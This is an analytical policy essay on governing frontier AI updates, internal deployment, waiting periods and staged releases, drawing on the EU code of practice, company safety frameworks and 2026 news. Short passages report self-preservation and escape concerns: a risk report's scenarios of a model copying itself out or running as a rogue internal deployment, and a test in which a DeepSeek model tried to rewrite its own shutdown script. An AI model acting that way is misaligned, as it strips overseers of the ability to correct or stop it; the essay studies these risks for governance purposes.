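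In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer makes sure its model doesn't discriminate by race, a software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but didn't intend it, and is the least able of the three to detect it. An audit before release would have found nothing wrong. With many such users, there would be at least as many models as customers, and each could gain abilities or lose safeguards in its own way.

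Current EU rules would handle this awkwardly. Learning from one agent's work would take far less than a third of the computing used for the original training, so the agent would almost certainly not become responsible for the result. The European Commission takes into account who controls a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) when deciding who modified it. If the developer hosts every customer's copy, the learning probably counts as the developer's own continued work, and the developer would have to assess all the copies. If customers run their own copies, perhaps nobody would have to assess the changes.

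Regulators could monitor individual copies of a model or restrict how developers let models change. Wilf-Townsend points out that monitoring could seriously invade users' privacy. He also accepts that continual learning may never arrive, or may amount to little more than a better memory.

### How the EU code reopens an assessment

The EU's code of practice is more specific than any of these laws about when a developer must reassess a model's risks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to developers of the most advanced models who choose to sign the code, and it combines frequent light checks with occasional full assessments.

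Each developer chooses its own trigger points and justifies them in its framework. These can be based on time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, inference compute, or the tools available to the model. At each point the developer runs lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks, which don't have to meet the code's full standard of rigour. If these tests, monitoring after release or a serious incident raise concerns, the developer widens the assessment or carries out a full one. An inference or systems gain can prompt the lighter tests if the developer has made it a trigger.

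A developer must complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, explaining the outcome and why it found the risks acceptable.

Measure 7.6 of the code then determines when the developer has to reopen that report. It must do so if it has reasonable grounds to believe that those reasons have been "materially undermined". The code gives five examples:

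- A condition that the developer itself listed in the earlier report has occurred.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially, for instance through post-training or more computing at use.
- People use the model in materially different ways or build it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New evidence or better tests suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

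If a new assessment is needed because of a deliberate change that the developer intends to release, the developer must finish the assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, the developer must also send an updated report at least every six months.

Measure 7.6 handles small changes better than California's undefined "substantially modified" because it uses the reasoning in the last report as a fixed baseline. A developer that has made eight minor updates has to consider whether that reasoning still holds after all eight combined. The second and third examples also directly cover capability gains that come from outside the model. But the code sets no numerical threshold for "materially", and the developer makes the first judgement.

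The six-month rule guards against a series of wrong judgements, but it has exceptions. The developer can skip the update if the model hasn't changed since the last report, if it will put a more capable model on the market within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The second exception makes sense before a major release, since the new model will need a full assessment anyway, but it suits frequent minor releases less well. A developer that releases a slightly better version every three weeks could argue that a more capable model is always less than a month away. The AI Office could reply that signatories have agreed to interpret the code in light of its purpose, and I think it would have the stronger argument.

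### The "similarly safe or safer" route

The third exception is part of a wider system of reduced checks. If a new model poses no more of a given systemic risk than a "safe reference model", the developer can skip or shorten parts of the full process for that risk. For example, it doesn't need to use independent outside evaluators.

The new model has to pass three tests. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the model to cause the harm. The model's scores on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, covering both general ability and abilities specific to the risk, must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. And the developer must have no other reasonable grounds, including known differences between the models, to expect a material increase in risk. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk,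 but must leave a safety margin for measurement error.

The European Commission code appears to prevent developers from using this rule to approve a long chain of near-equal versions by comparing each one only with the version before it. A model can serve as the reference only if it went through the full assessment itself or was on the market before the code appeared. A developer that has fully assessed no version since version 1 would therefore have to compare version 10 with version 1.

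The code doesn't explicitly bar a model that took the reduced route from serving as a reference model, but its wording suggests that it can't. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months either to find another or to complete the skipped parts of the full assessment. This implies that a model on the reduced route hasn't yet completed the process. At the recent pace of Claude Opus releases, a developer could release three or four more versions in those six months before finishing the missing work.

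The exemption for older models is harder to defend. A model that was on the market before the code can be a reference even if it never had a full assessment, provided the developer knows it well and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The exemption hardly matters for models far more capable than those of 2025, because they would score higher than the old reference and fail the comparison. It matters more for small, cheap models that only now match the best systems of 2025.

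### What companies have promised

Companies wrote reassessment triggers before governments did, and the early ones were numerical. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model fully assessed, meaning a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Effective compute measures the computing used in training and counts improvements in method as additional computing.

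The baseline matters a great deal under such a rule. Suppose a developer releases an update every two months and each multiplies effective compute by 1.4.

| Update | Months since last full assessment | Increase over previous version | Increase since last full assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 4 | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |
| 3 | 6 | 1.4 times | 2.7 times |
| 4 | 8 | 1.4 times | 3.8 times |
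| 5 | 10 | 1.4 times | 5.4 times |

The fifth update reaches the fourfold trigger if the developer compares each version with the last fully assessed one, as Anthropic's rule required, but no update ever does if the developer compares each version with the previous one. When each update multiplies effective compute by g, it takes ln T / ln g updates, rounded up, to reach a trigger of T. At gains of 10% each, reaching a factor of four would take 15 updates.

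In this example, the six-month limit would have been reached first, after the third update. The computing trigger prompts a new assessment when progress is fast, and the six-month limit prompts one when progress is slow or the computing measure misses gains.

Errors can also build up when a developer estimates the gain from each update and multiplies the estimates. If it underestimates each increase as 1.26 times, it calls for an assessment only at the sixth update, when the true total increase is about 7.5 times. Testing the latest version directly against the baseline would avoid this.

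Anthropic dropped this trigger in its 2026 rewrite of the policy, which relies on periodic Risk Reports instead. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already moved away from numerical triggers. In its first framework, published in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its later rule calls for another assessment when a model has "meaningful new capabilities". OpenAI's 2023 framework called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute. The April 2025 version covers changes in deployment that make earlier findings no longer reasonably applicable, and incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

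This shift is reasonable because training compute became a worse guide to capability once more of the gains came from post-training and inference compute, and because a numerical trigger can require expensive tests of a model that has hardly changed. But the newer rules are harder for outsiders to check. They are also partly circular, because a developer has to test an update to find out whether it has brought new capabilities or an unexpected gain. The rules can therefore work only if the developer runs some tests on every update, whatever it expects to find. A regular report is less prone to this problem because it is due whether or not anyone has noticed a change, though a model can change a lot between reports.

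Outside reviewers have given the frameworks low marks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. In the category that includes continuous monitoring against set thresholds, the median was 21%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54% overall.

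These marks measure whether a commitment appears in a document, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it, and they predate Anthropic's rewrite. The more useful finding for reassessment is that most of the companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to significant actions. If a trigger is written that way, an outsider can't show that the company should have acted on it.

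### Lessons from medical devices

Medical device regulators have dealt with long series of small changes for decades. In the United States, many devices reach the market through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, instead of proving from scratch that it is safe and effective. That older device may itself have qualified by comparison with a still older one.

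In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the approvals behind a hip replacement that its maker, DePuy, recalled in 2010 because too many patients needed it replaced early. The approvals relied on a chain of comparisons with earlier devices that went back more than five decades and included 95 devices. The FDA did not require a clinical trial before the hip went on sale. Each comparison might have looked reasonable by itself, but together they connected the hip to devices that differed from it in important ways.

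If my reading is correct, the EU's code avoids the main weakness of this system, because a model that took the reduced route can't become the reference for the next one. But the code shares a smaller weakness, because devices sold before the 1976 law that created the device route could serve as a starting point without modern testing, and so can AI models that were on the market before the code.

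The FDA is stricter when a manufacturer changes its own device. Its guidance tells the manufacturer to compare the changed device with the version the agency last cleared, not the latest version on sale, so a series of minor changes can together require a new application. AI developers could adopt this rule directly, since they would need only a record of what was last assessed and a way to test against it.

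Since December 2022, US law has also allowed manufacturers to get some changes approved in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, while any other changes go through the normal process. This works well for an AI tool that reads X-rays, for example, because the manufacturer can commit to retraining it on images from more hospitals and releasing the result only if accuracy stays above a stated level.

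A general-purpose model is harder to plan for. Its developer can't list everything a new round of training might teach it, and the dangerous abilities are often ones nobody aimed for. A plan could still cover routine changes, such as translation fixes or a cheaper way of running the same model, and state the tests that the result has to pass. The European Commission code already has a weak version of this. Every Model Report must describe in general terms how the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. Developers don't need the AI Office's approval for these intentions, but the office can compare them with what happened. An unforeseen gain in capability would be a good reason for a full assessment.

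The comparison with devices also has limits. A developer can often withdraw a bad update within hours, while replacing a worn hip implant requires surgery. That makes it more reasonable to accept some uncertainty about an AI update, at least where the possible harm is also reversible. Scale is a reason for more caution, because an update to a popular model can reach millions of people in a day, while surgeons implant hips one at a time.

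### The cost of assessing everything

Developers could avoid missing a gradual change by assessing every update in full. Under the European Commission code, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. Recent Claude Opus versions came out six to ten weeks apart, so four weeks of testing would take up 40% to 67% of the time between releases.

Reassessing every minor update takes money and delays releases. It also leaves skilled evaluators, who are scarce, with less time for new tests of the abilities that matter most, because they are busy repeating standard ones. A long queue also holds up safety fixes. And if every small update takes as much work to assess as a large one, developers have a reason to save up changes and release them together, which would lose the advantages of small steps.

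The code partly addresses this objection. Signatories don't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still valid, so a second full assessment should usually take less work than the first. A deliberate change also doesn't require a full assessment unless it materially undermines the reasons in the last report, which a simple safety repair shouldn't do.

A developer can go further and match the tests to the type of update. A change to the app's layout needs no tests for dangerous abilities. A stronger filter needs tests of whether it works and whether it blocks legitimate requests. If the developer gives the model web access or a larger reasoning budget, it should repeat the tests whose results depend on tools or computing power, even though the model is the same. After new post-training, it should run a broad set of automated tests, compare the results with those of the last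 fully assessed version, and do a full assessment if the total gain since then is large. If it gives more people access, it should reassess who might misuse the model, even if the model's abilities haven't changed.

This takes much less work than assessing everything, but it relies on classifying each update correctly beforehand. A process that checked only for new technical abilities would probably have classified GPT-4o's flattering update as minor. It is therefore sensible to run a short set of automated tests after every change to the model, its instructions or its safeguards, even those that seem harmless. A developer could also pick a few supposedly minor updates at random each year and assess them in full. If those assessments kept finding material changes, the developer would know that its categories were wrong.

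## Governing a new model's use inside the company

Internal use is the first stage of deployment and can last a long time. An assessment before release comes late if the developer's staff have already used the model for months. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay on a software blog, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had held its Mythos model back from February to June. Selected organisations got access in April, and before that hardly anyone outside Anthropic could have judged the model.

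Staff can do things with a new model that few customers can, such as connecting it to the company's code, letting it run experiments on the company's computers, and having it produce data to train its successor. According to Fudan University's summary of Anthropic's figures, Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, and engineers merged about eight times as much code each quarter as in 2024. The university also notes that lines of code are not the same as productivity. Even so, a fault in a model that writes this much code could affect the systems that train and monitor the next one.

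Anthropic treats internal use of a new model as a risk in itself. Its risk report on Mythos Preview examines several ways the model might contribute to serious harm. In one, the model would copy itself out of the company's systems. In another, which the report calls "persistent rogue internal deployment", a copy would keep working inside the company but outside its control.

Outsiders see less of internal use than of any other stage. Customers can notice when an assistant's answers change, but an internal model is not listed in any changelog and has no dated version that a start-up could test.

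In other ways, internal use is the easiest stage to govern. The company knows every user, can record what each one does, and can withdraw access without breaking anyone else's product. Faults that staff find never reach the public. But even after the company withdraws access, the code and data the model produced stay in use until somebody replaces them.

### Two models that stayed inside

OpenAI said in a July 2026 post that it had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks and then restored limited access. A company can therefore stage access among its own staff much as it would among customers.

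Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, "Model 2", on 14 August 2026 in a 186-page risk report, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's description of the model as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", which was then its strongest released model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that staff used both models heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions for internal purposes only.

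That is a plausible explanation, and Anthropic said the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. But a rule that calls for tests before release doesn't cover an unreleased model. Model 2 can still affect the public if the company uses it to help build a later product.

Anthropic was also less sure than before how such models affect the speed of its research. Webull, an investor news service, reported that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic's most concrete tests had stopped showing improvements. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before.

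Outside reviewers at METR had already written, in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that the evidence in Anthropic's original February report would probably not have convinced them of its "very low" rating for this risk, although later evidence had helped. They recommended larger staff surveys with more detailed answer options, and other indicators that would give earlier warning.

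Tech Trenches reports that METR later worked inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, and found that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Most of the gain came from AI helping researchers rather than working alone. METR measured the growth of capability, while Anthropic was estimating the speed of its research, so the finding doesn't contradict the August report. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

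### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation and listed steps that Anthropic was already taking. His main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. He described a spectrum from models writing code that filters training data, which they have done for years, to a model building its successor with no human involvement, and the successor doing the same. Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its successor this way but might be able to in the near future.

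Dario Amodei proposes a waiting period between the end of a model's training and its use in capability research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes two versions of the proposal, one for Anthropic and one for all frontier developers. Under the first, Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on the capabilities of future models during the first 14 days after training it. The second would legally require all frontier developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially.

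Safety and security work is exempt. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also notes that Amodei called Anthropic's steps experiments and not permanent commitments.

Anthropic also moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January and postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models.

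*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that six weeks is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and where Lifland works. The model suggests that the training delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

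The two men are measuring different things. A later start can put a company behind its competitors while barely slowing the underlying research. Amodei acknowledged in a note that smaller experiments continued during the delay and would make up for part of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The delay probably did more for security. Anthropic moved staff to that work and says it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

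### How much a wait slows the loop

Without a limit, development rounds can keep getting shorter, because each better model speeds up the research needed for its successor. A waiting period sets a minimum time for each round, because no model can contribute to its successor until the wait is over. A chain in which each model helps to build the next can have at most 26 links in a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait, and four with a 90-day wait.

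The added delay depends on what researchers do in the meantime. If all capability work stopped during each wait, waits of 14, 60 or 90 days would add 84, 360 or 540 days over six generations of models. But researchers can keep using the previous model, which reduces the delay. Suppose each new model makes research 1.2 times as fast as the one before. In a 60-day wait, researchers with the older model do as much work as they would have done in 50 days with the new one, so they lose 10 days per generation, or 60 days over six generations.

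In general, if the new model makes research s times as fast and each generation takes longer than the wait, the time lost per generation is

wait × (1 − 1/s).

| Length of wait | Delay over six generations if capability work stops | Delay if each new model makes research 1.2 times as fast | Delay if each new model makes research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 14 days | 42 days |
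| 60 days | 360 days | 60 days | 180 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 90 days | 270 days |

A wait therefore causes little delay when a new model is barely more useful than the old one, and more when it is much more useful, which is sensible for a measure meant to slow development. The simple multiplication thus gives the maximum delay, and the actual delay is probably much smaller.

Lifland's estimates support this. His group modelled a wait that begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by a median of 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by medians of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These figures are highly uncertain, but the estimated delay to full automation of AI research is roughly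 one waiting period, not six.

Lifland calls it generous to assume that the wait would cover every incremental improvement. The proposed law would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a developer that improved its internal model by a few points every two weeks might never produce one significantly better than its predecessor. Lawmakers could close this gap by comparing each new version with the last one that completed a wait.

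The start of the 14-day wait also needs a definition. Anthropic counts from the end of training, but a developer may keep post-training a model while its staff use it. If every further round restarted the wait, staff could never use the model for capability research. If no round did, the developer could wait 14 days with an early version and then improve it without waiting again.

### Is 14 days enough?

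Häggström, who writes about the risk of AI catastrophe, says the inadequacy of 14 days left him almost speechless. He assumes, generously by his own account, that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its AI, and he also assumes no progress happens during the waits. Even then, humanity would gain only 84 days. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its competitors do, and he objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait on his own.

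The conclusion that Anthropic should stop depends on how likely catastrophe is, which the arithmetic can't settle. But if anything, Häggström overestimates the delay, since Lifland's medians are well below 84 days.

Amodei argues that even a limited delay prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and The Straits Times reports that he may lengthen the delay over time. Lifland, who wants AI research to pause altogether, still calls the 14-day delay "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique before a longer wait is needed.

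A wait can also give people time to study a model before it influences the next one. For that purpose, 14 days looks short, because it is only 10 business days, half the minimum given as appropriate for most evaluations in the EU's code. A wait of 60 days would leave time for the tests and for a decision about the results. But it would also be a burden, because at the recent pace of Claude Opus releases, a new version would often become available for capability research at about the time its successor arrived.

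The exemption for safety work is hard to avoid. Researchers can't study a new model without using it, and delaying better monitoring would defeat the purpose of restricting the model's use. But the boundary between safety work and capability work is unclear. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is strengthening its pre-training data and its reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks on which it trains models) to improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits human values. These changes could easily make the next model more capable as well.

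Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic draws this boundary itself. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge it, but he doesn't say that anyone checks the 14 days or publishes a record of which jobs used the new model. Such a record would be fairly easy to keep, and embedded evaluators (outside experts who work within a company) could inspect it. Better evidence supports the training delay. Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and Tech Trenches accepts that something in the schedule probably changed, because a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk.

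### Companies that do not wait

A voluntary wait binds only the company that adopts it, so Anthropic's rule doesn't stop a competitor from using a new model internally on the day it finishes training. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article, observes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, though these releases don't show how Google uses its models internally.

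Amodei agrees that voluntary measures are not enough and argues that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) replies that an American law would bind only American developers. It cites the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index in November. Although Hot Air is a partisan site and one index is weak evidence, the limited reach of an American law is a real problem.

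The objection is weakest when a wait slows research only slightly. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. Six waits of 60 days could use up all of that if capability work stopped during them. If work continued without the new model, and each new model would have made research 1.2 times as fast, the same waits would delay research by about two months, or between a sixth and a third of the lead. Lifland believes a safe path needs many years of slowdown, which no lead of this size could cover, so he thinks an international agreement is likely to be necessary.

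### What the law requires before release

California's SB 53 covers internal use, though less strictly than release. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so internal use doesn't by itself require a public transparency report. But large frontier developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also describe how they review their assessments and safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company.

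They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The state keeps these summaries confidential, so officials may learn about a model like Model 2 long before the public does, but the law doesn't let them block its use or require a waiting period.

The EU's code of practice also applies during development. A signatory can use wider staff access as a trigger for the lighter tests, and it must protect the model against theft by outsiders and insiders. But the deadline for the full assessment depends on when the model goes on the market, and the code sets no equally clear date for a model that is never marketed.

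The EU's broad definition of a model may help, because the continuing duty to assess risk would cover an internal version from the same pre-training run as a released one. But a version from a new pre-training run could stay inside the company for months before the deadline for a full assessment applied.

Amodei's proposed law would be stricter than either. Developers would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or deployed it internally, and the government could block the training or the deployment. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes over how to use it, because the science of risk assessment is still weak. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the assessments would have much effect. He says a developer could probably satisfy the rule with a report that revealed little, and he doesn't see how a law could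 specify a report that would be hard to game.

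## Opening access in stages

A developer has much less control over outside users than over its own staff, which is the main reason to give outsiders access gradually. OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019, although its stages were successively larger versions of the model, each of which anyone could download.

### From GPT-2 to selected customers

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It released only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the values a model learns in training), because it feared that people would use the full model for spam, impersonation and fake news. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

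OpenAI and its outside partners used the nine months to study the model. In May, OpenAI published sample texts from all four sizes so that researchers could train software to recognise machine-written text. By November it had a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, and it reported no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey run with Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full model's texts at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI cited this small gap as a reason to release the full model. The gap with the 355-million-parameter version, which scored 6.07, was larger and would have been less reassuring.

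By then OpenAI had little left to withhold, because two graduate students at Brown University had trained and published a model of the same size in August, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

Size was a crude limit, and OpenAI couldn't reverse a stage because anyone who had downloaded a version could keep it. With GPT-3 in 2020, the company moved to access through its own servers, at first for people on a waiting list. This let it see requests, block some of them and cut off customers who abused the model. "Staged release" has had no precise meaning since, but for models on a company's servers it usually means giving more people access over time rather than releasing larger models.

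### Four things a stage can limit

The most visible limit is on who gets access. A developer can restrict access to customers it trusts, people in one country, or a random sample of all users.

A staged release can also limit which abilities are available. The same model might answer ordinary programming questions for everybody but help with hacking only for verified security teams. Developers can wait to add web access or let customers train the model further until they have seen how people use the basic version.

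A cap on total use limits the damage. If one session in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a cap of 50,000 sessions means about five bad ones. A cap for each customer also makes it harder to have a model try the same attack thousands of times, which matters because using more computing power when running a model can make it much more capable.

Finally, access can expire on a set date unless the developer renews it. Without an expiry date, a trial can turn into a permanent service because nobody decides to end it.

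Organisations that use AI can stage changes too. The Australian Government's *Statement 35* requires public agencies to phase in new versions, for example by sending only part of their traffic to the new one. Agencies also have to manage each change properly, which typically includes checking whether they can switch off a supplier's automatic updates. Switching them off would have protected the healthcare start-up whose assistant changed without warning.

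### The limited releases of 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to offer to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic considered broad release irresponsible because the model was so good at hacking. It gave chosen technology partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could gain an advantage before less careful developers had equally capable models.

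The partners had exclusive access to the model for about two of the four months in which Anthropic held it back. In June, Anthropic launched two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a supposedly safer version for general users. It took both offline within days on government orders.

In June, a US executive order had set up a framework for federal officials to examine the most advanced models for national-security risks for up to 30 days before public release. The order called participation voluntary. Thirty days is about 21 business days, barely more than is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code, so officials would have little time left to discuss the results or check any fixes.

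The framework was still unfinished on 26 June, when OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that about 20 customers got access, all with the administration's approval. OpenAI said that Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold and was better at finding and fixing software flaws than at carrying out attacks. It also acknowledged that there could be unforeseen risks, especially if people combined Sol with other tools, but a group of about 20 customers is unlikely to try many of those combinations.

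OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra differently in September. It had rated Astra "Critical" for cyber attacks under its own safety framework, the first of its models to reach that level. According to the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to loosen those restrictions for more users through a separate programme. The lasting limit was therefore on what the model would do, and OpenAI can't have learned much from giving the first organisations access only days earlier.

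Google chose narrower access at the end of that month. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company was withholding Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public "for now".

A limited release does not always lead to a wider one. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI decided on 28 September to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

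Anthropic paused general releases in November because its safeguards against misuse weren't strong enough, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Freedom Bunker reports that the pause will last until the company gets better at flagging misuse. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others.

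Scripps News quotes Amodei as calling the delays "costly". Anthropic's shares still closed 15.9% higher on the day of his essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading is a poor measure of the cost, but it is some evidence that investors don't always punish a company for holding a model back.

### Models that people can download

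Staged access does not work the same way for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the Chinese developer because the documents for its V3.2 model mentioned no safety tests before release. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published the 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*. The new policy sets conditions for publishing the weights of future models.

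DeepSeek now decides separately whether to offer a model through its servers and whether to release its weights, so approval for the website doesn't extend to downloads, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). The company rates each model in four areas: cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company rates each area separately, so a model with a mediocre overall score can still face restrictions.

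If a model is weaker in an area than the strongest open-weight model, DeepSeek can publish it under its standard procedures. If it matches or beats the strongest open model but falls short of the leading closed ones, DeepSeek must do extra analysis, take measures to reduce the risk, get approval from an ethics committee and consider releasing the model in phases. If a model matches the leading closed models in any area, DeepSeek may publish the weights only after documenting a safety margin below its "red lines", the levels of danger it will not accept. Inc. Russia reports that if DeepSeek can't show this margin, it may postpone the release, substitute another version or restrict particular abilities.

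DeepSeek also tests models it may release for download without the filters that protect its online service, because those filters aren't included with the weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes an outside test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them. A developer that tested only the protected version would badly underestimate the risk from the downloadable one.

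This is an improvement, but outsiders will find it hard to check. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full safety-margin analyses. The Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety-test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. DeepSeek could improve on that record by publishing its safety-test results.

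A developer could release weights in stages by publishing smaller versions of a model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that some weights might one day go only to verified users for approved purposes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also favours tiers, with the openness of each release depending on demonstrated safety. But if a single verified user leaked the weights, anyone could get them and the restricted stage would be over.

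China's government seems to be moving towards tiers of its own. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect it to allow free release of basic models, review the security of frontier ones and keep the most sensitive for domestic use. The domestic-use rule would be a state-enforced limit on access, as exposed to leaks as other such limits. Limits on a model's abilities, however, can remain in place when its weights are copied. For example, Alibaba and Tencent have released models with weakened hacking skills, though determined users may be able to train some of that skill back in.

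### Writing an exit test

The table compares the DeepSeek policy with the five limited releases and pauses. It leaves out the amount of use because the companies said much less about that than about who could use a model and for what.

| Case | Who had access | Limit on abilities | Length | Who decided | What ended the stage, or would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Chosen technology partners | None reported | About two months | Anthropic | Launch of successor models |
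| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | About 20 approved customers | Stronger safeguards | "Coming weeks" | OpenAI, at the government's request | Wider release planned after the testing period |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Selected organisations, then paying users | Advanced cyber help blocked for the public | Days | OpenAI | Planned wider rollout |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September | Limited outside users | None reported | "For now" | Google | No condition reported |
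| Anthropic's pause, November | No general customers for new frontier models | Not applicable | Open-ended | Anthropic | Better detection of misuse |
| DeepSeek's policy, December | Online users, but no downloads, if a model fails the conditions | Possible | Open-ended | DeepSeek | A documented safety margin |

The last column lists launches, plans and general aims, but no criterion that an outsider could check. An exit test would supply one. It is a rule, written before the stage begins, that states what the developer must observe before admitting more people. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives developers sample wording and placeholder sections for a whole framework, and an exit test would fit easily into such a framework.

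The hard part is choosing how many sessions to observe before widening access. Suppose a developer watches 10,000 sessions and sees no harm. If each session has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, so the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million sessions would produce about 30,000 harmful events.

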